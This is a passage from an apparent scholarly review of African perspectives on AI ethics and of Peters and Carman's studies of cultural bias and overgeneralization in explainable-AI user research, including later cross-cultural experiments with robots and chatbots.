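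Near the end of his paper, Robbins makes a point that is harder for Carman and Rosman to answer. A program for spotting cancerous moles worked poorly on patients with dark skin. It didn't base its decisions on skin colour, so an explanation of a particular diagnosis wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem, but testing the program on dark-skinned patients would have. The same is true of the facial recognition software that Carman and Rosman mention in their 2021 article. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found it to be less accurate for women and people of colour. To catch failures of this kind, African users need developers to test systems on people like them, whether or not the systems' decisions can be explained.

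Robbins doesn't dispute that explanations can teach researchers something, so he doesn't refute Carman and Rosman's practical argument. That argument gives researchers a reason to want explanations, but not a moral duty to provide them. Robbins holds that explanations are chiefly for whoever uses a system, such as the doctor or the loan officer, whereas Gevaert and colleagues want disaster planners to answer to the people they plan for. Gevaert and colleagues have the better view when the planners work far away and have never met those people, because the planners, as users, may be no more able than the developer to notice what has gone wrong.

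### What appeals to Ubuntu achieve

Gwagwa and colleagues go further than Carman and Rosman by recommending ubuntu as a guide to applying AI principles around the world. Two scholars asked in 2025 what such recommendations achieve.

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, thinks ubuntu is too vague to guide AI. Its best-known summary is that a person is a person through other people, and Yilma doesn't see how a software developer could apply that. He also doubts that it represents the whole continent, since it is mainly a southern African idea and may not be very influential even there. He then looked for it in the five national AI strategies that African governments had published in English, those of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's came close, mentioning peace and solidarity in a long list of key concepts with no guidance on how to apply them.

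Five strategies are a small sample for a continent of fifty-five countries, as Yilma acknowledges. A government may also leave a value out of a strategy about economic growth even though its citizens live by it. His criticism that ubuntu is vague is stronger, and other researchers partly share it. Barrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 50 documents from philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and computing to find African values that could guide data science. They are more hopeful than Yilma that such values exist, but they too found it hard to tell from the literature how the proposed principles relate to what data scientists do.

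Yilma argues against people who recommend ubuntu, but Carman and Rosman's case for explicability doesn't depend on ubuntu. Their case against autonomy is more open to Yilma's criticism because it relies on communitarian values being common across Africa. Yilma's findings about Egypt also show why Carman and Rosman wanted people to examine borrowed principles. Egypt's 2023 charter for responsible AI includes transparency and explainability among its five principles, and it presents Egypt as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Yilma found nothing distinctively Egyptian in the charter. Carman and Rosman would presumably welcome its inclusion of explainability but want to know whether anyone had asked if the principle suited Egypt.

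Anye Nyamnjoh criticises how scholars use ubuntu. In *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an essay first published on the blog Afrika Techno Policy, he describes a pattern in which a writer lists the ethical problems of AI, introduces ubuntu as the alternative to Western individualism, and praises care and solidarity without changing the analysis of the problems. He makes an exception for some work on privacy. One person's phone records also reveal whom she calls, and a model trained on them may affect neighbours who never agreed to it, so her consent can't settle whether a company may use them. Some writers have therefore proposed that communities govern such data as a shared resource. Nyamnjoh is looking for proposals like this, which would change what companies and governments have to do.

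By that standard, Carman and Rosman's conclusion is modest, because they examined a European principle and recommended adopting it. Shabane makes a related complaint about Wiredu, arguing that a philosophical tradition that keeps borrowing concepts and creates none of its own will leave its members "perpetual students" of another culture. The complaint is partly fair when applied to the 2020 paper, but people who adopt a principle for different reasons may apply it differently. If explanations are owed to communities, for example, a developer might have to explain a flood model at a public meeting and take questions, whereas a European regulator would accept a letter to each person affected. Gevaert and colleagues move in this direction by calling for local people to take part in design.

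These writers offer little direct criticism of Carman and Rosman. Gwagwa and colleagues discuss the pair's paper by name and agree with it. Nyamnjoh's essay doesn't mention them.

### Whether to build the robot at all

In her remarks to Mackay in 2025, Carman asked why engineers were trying to use robots to look after frail people or keep lonely ones company, a question that comes before any choice of principles. She also asked why more people are lonely, and why others are so quick to hand over the care of frail and lonely people. The robots might help, she said, but people could become less ethical by giving up work "that makes us deeply human".

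She had made a similar objection in her 2021 paper on moral enhancement, arguing that suppressing a troublesome emotion leaves its causes in place. A companion robot might likewise make an old man less lonely without changing whatever left him alone. He might reasonably answer that his children work in another city and that without the robot he would have nobody. Carman's question is therefore better put to a government or company deciding what to fund than to the man himself.

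Some organisations already ask a version of this question. Gevaert and colleagues describe a Red Cross and Red Crescent scheme that releases money before a predicted disaster strikes. When someone proposes an AI model for the prediction, a committee checks whether the model is valid and whether a simpler system based on expert judgment would be more suitable.

Carman told Mackay that it is hard to get researchers in different disciplines to take each other seriously, and especially hard to get scientists to listen to an ethicist. She values the MIND Institute as a place where they meet as equals. She said that even a wonderful project can benefit from someone with the courage to ask whether its makers "should be doing it in the first place". The Red Cross committee asks this question as part of an official procedure, but a philosopher at a MIND seminar has to rely on persuasion.

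## How explainable AI is tested, and on whom

An explanation of an AI decision is of little use to people who can't understand it, so developers often run user studies. They show volunteers an AI system's output with an explanation and ask, for instance, how clear the explanation is. In 2023, Peters and Carman reviewed a decade of these studies to find out whether researchers had tested enough people to support their conclusions. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman asked which cultures the volunteers came from. That question is close to Carman's earlier work with Rosman. Rosman and Caroline Gevaert both commented on the 2024 paper.

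Both reviews cover papers from January 2012 to July 2022, so they describe the field before ChatGPT came out that November.

### How Peters and Carman counted

In July 2022 Peters and Carman searched two indexes of academic literature and the preprint server arXiv for papers on explainable AI and its users. The search returned 2,523 results, or 1,988 without duplicates. They read the titles and abstracts to find papers that reported tests on more than five people, and added 14 more by following citations. This gave them 220 papers for the first review and, under slightly different criteria, 206 for the second. Since both reviews used the same search, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

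Peters and Carman classified every paper separately and then compared their answers. They called a paper "restricted" if its conclusions were only about the participants or the group the researchers had recruited them from. A single broader claim, about users or people in general, made the whole paper "unrestricted", even if other sentences were more careful. In one paper, for example, the researchers wrote that "human users tend to favor" explanations of an AI's general policy over explanations of single actions. Peters and Carman's restricted version changes only "tend" to "tended".

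They defend this strict rule by pointing out that researchers usually revise a paper several times and could have qualified a claim they thought too broad. That seems optimistic, because "users prefer" is ordinary shorthand and few people would correct it. Peters and Carman have used such shorthand themselves, in a claim that counts as unrestricted under their own rule. In a 2024 article for The Conversation, they wrote that their research suggests "XAI developers are not sensitive to potential cultural differences", though they had reviewed only papers in English, none later than mid-2022.

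The rule is still a useful measure of how researchers write, if not of what they believe. This wording matters because a developer who reads that users prefer something may well build it for everyone. The classification also seems fairly reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between Peters and Carman ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the classifications. Two researchers from outside the project judged the scope of conclusions in a quarter of the papers, with agreement of 0.66 and 0.74.

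### How many people is enough?

In 194 of the 220 papers in the first review (88.2 per cent), the researchers gave no reason for the number of people they tested. Peters and Carman would have accepted almost any reason, including a small budget or the size of earlier studies. The usual standard for quantitative work is a power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

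Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a study that found no difference was too small. If half of all people understand one explanation and 60 per cent understand another, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. If 80 per cent understood the second explanation, about 40 in each group would be enough.

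Peters and Carman acknowledge that a small study can be sensible when a team only wants quick feedback on a new design. But only 11 of the 220 papers presented the work as a pilot or as exploratory, and 150 of the 220 (68.2 per cent) generalized beyond the people studied. Participants' backgrounds also matter, because a programmer may find a table of importance scores much easier to read than other people do. Yet in 107 of the 152 papers on lay users, Peters and Carman found no sign that researchers had asked participants about a technical background.

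Their least secure result is that broader claims were not associated with larger samples. The quantitative papers did show a slight correlation of 0.168, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.061, where the usual threshold is 0.05). When Peters and Carman left out papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, the correlation was 0.205 and significant (p = 0.027). They reasonably kept those papers in the main analysis to see how researchers generalize before reviewers intervene, but the two correlations are so similar that there is probably a weak link in both cases. That link would not justify the broad claims, because a large sample of one kind of person may still be weak evidence about anyone else.

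Peters did most of the intellectual work on this paper. According to its author note, he designed the study, analysed the data and developed the argument, and he and Carman shared the data collection and editing. The division was similar in 2024, when he also wrote the first draft and she helped to collect and classify the data and revise the text. Carman's name comes first on their article for general readers, which AIhub also published as *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), so she may have contributed more to it.

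### Inner states and circumstances

The second review starts from a hypothesis about how people explain behaviour. Suppose a driver stops at a red light. An internalist explanation refers to the driver's inner states, such as believing that the light is red and not wanting to break the rules. An externalist explanation refers to circumstances such as roles, norms and context. In this case, the light is red and the rules require drivers to stop.

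Peters and Carman cite psychological studies, several from the 1980s and 1990s, in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's attitudes, character or beliefs. Participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned social norms, economic circumstances or the difficulty of a task. They might say, for example, that a man robbed a bank because of economic hardship. Peters and Carman link this difference to the contrast between individualist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as independent, and collectivist ones, where people tend to see themselves as interdependent. Individualist cultures are most common in WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), which have about 12 per cent of the world's population.

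AI explanations often have internalist wording. One program that recommends exercises to learners explains its choice with "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Peters and Carman propose an externalist alternative: "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!" They hypothesize that people in collectivist cultures may prefer externalist explanations, and may trust a system less if it offers only internalist ones.

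Some XAI researchers recommend explanations that resemble beliefs and desires because people explain one another's actions that way. If this comparison with human behaviour is right, the researchers need to consider that people in many countries may explain one another's actions differently. One could object that people needn't explain machines as they explain each other, since someone who thinks poverty made a man rob a bank can still want to know what is wrong inside a car that won't start. Peters and Carman have a good answer to this, because if the comparison fails, the researchers lose one of their reasons for the recommendation.

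The hypothesis is more speculative for Africa, since none of the countries Peters and Carman name in the paper when describing the psychological evidence is African. In The Conversation, they describe societies across Africa and south Asia as commonly collectivist, but are rightly cautious, saying only that internalist explanations are "not obviously preferred" there.

### Whom the researchers tested

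Peters and Carman found no sign in 193 of the 206 papers in the second review (93.7 per cent) that the researchers were aware that culture might affect how people respond to AI explanations. In 99 papers (48.1 per cent), the researchers didn't report which country or region their participants came from. Of the other 107 papers, 87 (81.3 per cent) had only WEIRD participants. The United States appeared in 53 papers, Britain in 13 and India in four. One paper mentioned participants from Africa, without naming a country.

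Peters and Carman also classed 183 papers (88.8 per cent) as focused on internalist explanations. They applied this label broadly, to any explanation that claimed to capture the factors inside a model that determined its decision, whether or not it used a word like "thinks". If a bank's software reported that an applicant's irregular income counted most heavily against her, that explanation would be internalist by their definition. But it refers to her economic circumstances, so it might satisfy someone who usually explains behaviour by circumstances. A more telling figure is that only seven papers considered explanations that cited things like social rules or social functions. None compared people's responses to the two kinds.

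Of the 107 papers with information on participants' origins, 75 (70.1 per cent) had unrestricted conclusions. Such conclusions might be defensible if they came from studies of a broad range of people, so Peters and Carman compared the papers by sample type. Unrestricted conclusions appeared in 63 of the 87 papers with only WEIRD samples (72 per cent), 7 of the 11 with mixed samples (64 per cent) and 5 of the 9 with only non-WEIRD samples (56 per cent). If anything, researchers with mixed samples drew unrestricted conclusions a little less often than those who had tested only WEIRD people.

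These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.51). If the type of sample had no influence on how broadly researchers wrote, differences at least this large would appear about half the time. But only 20 papers had anything other than a purely WEIRD sample, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Peters and Carman's criticism doesn't depend much on this test, because 56 of the 75 papers with unrestricted conclusions mentioned participants from only one country or region.

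Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews of XAI user studies. In 28, the reviewers didn't mention that cultural differences might limit the results, and in 32 they didn't comment on the predominance of WEIRD participants. Only one review contained a warning about overgeneralizing from experiments, and Peters and Carman found overgeneralizations in that one too.

### Is a broad conclusion a hasty one?

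Peters and Carman accept that a broad conclusion drawn from a narrow sample can be correct, and that some researchers may have had good grounds for thinking that culture made no difference to their results. But they argue that such researchers should have stated those grounds, and that hardly any did. They therefore call most of the unrestricted conclusions hasty, meaning broader than the evidence and justification in each paper could support.

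This can't be a general rule, because nobody can list every human difference they assume to be irrelevant. Researchers don't need to explain why they ignored their participants' height, for example. Culture is different only if there is some reason to expect it to matter, so Peters and Carman need the psychological studies as well as the counts. Their argument doesn't require the hypothesis about externalist explanations to be true, because they also cite studies in which Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Americans did, and East Asian participants preferred more indirect communication. It would be enough for some of these differences to carry over to AI.

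The contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures is disputed, and Peters and Carman warn that it can encourage stereotypes. They use it to interpret differences between some members of each population, not to define anyone's culture. The contrast may also be fairly mild. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025) found that people in both independent and interdependent societies mostly preferred to rely on themselves when making a decision, though less strongly where they saw themselves in terms of their relationships.

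Peters and Carman also had to use country or region as a stand-in for culture, so a Nigerian who had just moved to London would presumably count as a WEIRD participant. They respond that the papers rarely gave any other indication of participants' culture, and they cite research in which groupings such as ethnicity explained little beyond what nationality did. The approach is common in this field, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares attitudes to AI in Germany and China, also uses it.

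They suggest that researchers ask participants in future studies about their nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and individualist or collectivist attitudes, and then work out which of these best predicts their responses. If language or attitudes predicted responses better than nationality did, researchers could stop treating everyone in a country as alike.

Peters and Carman's other recommendations are easier to follow. They want researchers to report where participants come from or explain whom the results should apply to, and to write "US users" or "our participants" when that is what they mean. They also advise against relying on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, because about 80 per cent of its workers are in the United States. Sixty of the 206 studies had used it. They prefer the recruitment site Prolific or LabintheWild,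 a platform that other researchers built to reach a wider range of people. None of these sites will reach people without computers, so they think researchers still need to recruit those people in more conventional ways.

Peters and Carman acknowledge that excluding papers in languages other than English may have made the field look more Western than it was, especially since China produces so much AI research. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of research in a neighbouring field, reports a similar bias towards Western participants and also covers only papers in English.

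### Experiments with robots and chatbots

Peters and Carman said in 2024 that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to their paired outputs. That still seems to be true, but several later studies are relevant.

The closest study is Zhang and Kyong Lee's *But You Shouldn't Blame Me* (2025), which compared the reactions of 330 Americans and 368 South Koreans to robots that made mistakes. After a mistake, the robot apologized and blamed itself, apologized and blamed something external, denied the failure, or did nothing to repair trust. If Koreans prefer explanations that cite circumstances, the apology that blamed something external should have worked better with them than with Americans, but it didn't. After one type of mistake, Koreans responded significantly better to a robot that blamed itself than to one that denied the failure.

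Zhang and Kyong Lee note that this differs from the pattern when people try to repair trust with each other. The difference counts somewhat against the hypothesis, which assumes that people explain machines' behaviour in the same way they explain human behaviour. But an apology has a different purpose from an explanation of a medical diagnosis. A robot that blames its circumstances may seem to be making excuses, and a person could dislike that while still preferring externalist explanations when nothing has gone wrong.

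In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu varied the contextual information that a chatbot gave to 297 people in Germany and South Korea. The Koreans trusted AI more, and people's perceptions depended on a combination of their country, the topic and the type of explanation. These findings support Peters and Carman's general warning that a result from one country may not hold in another, but they don't show that Koreans wanted more context, which the hypothesis would predict.

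It is also unclear whether wording such as "Wiski thinks" suits Western users best. Peters and Carman cite an earlier study in which non-WEIRD participants emphasized that virtual agents were artificial, while WEIRD participants emphasized the agents' likeness to humans. By contrast, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that people in countries culturally further from the United States tended to see a chatbot as *more* humanlike (r = 0.52), although with only ten countries the result wasn't significant (p = 0.127).

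Testing the hypothesis directly requires deciding what counts as an internalist explanation, which is harder than it looks. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck asked 468 people in Britain to rate a household robot's explanations of its actions. The explanations gave the robot's goal, its belief or both, and people found those with both most useful. One belief explanation for why the robot had prepared a meal was "It was close to a usual mealtime." Kopecka and colleagues treat this as a report of the robot's mental state, but a listener could just as easily take it as an explanation by circumstances.

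Peters and Carman's Wiski example has a related problem. The externalist version includes a fact about other users that the internalist version leaves out, so people might prefer it just because it is more informative. Another of their pairs would be a fairer test. In the first version, a program called ShapeBot "knows" what it is looking at because it "realizes" certain things, and in the second, its "task" is to classify what it sees based on the same things. The two versions give nearly identical information, so if Koreans and Americans differed in which they preferred, the wording would probably be the reason.
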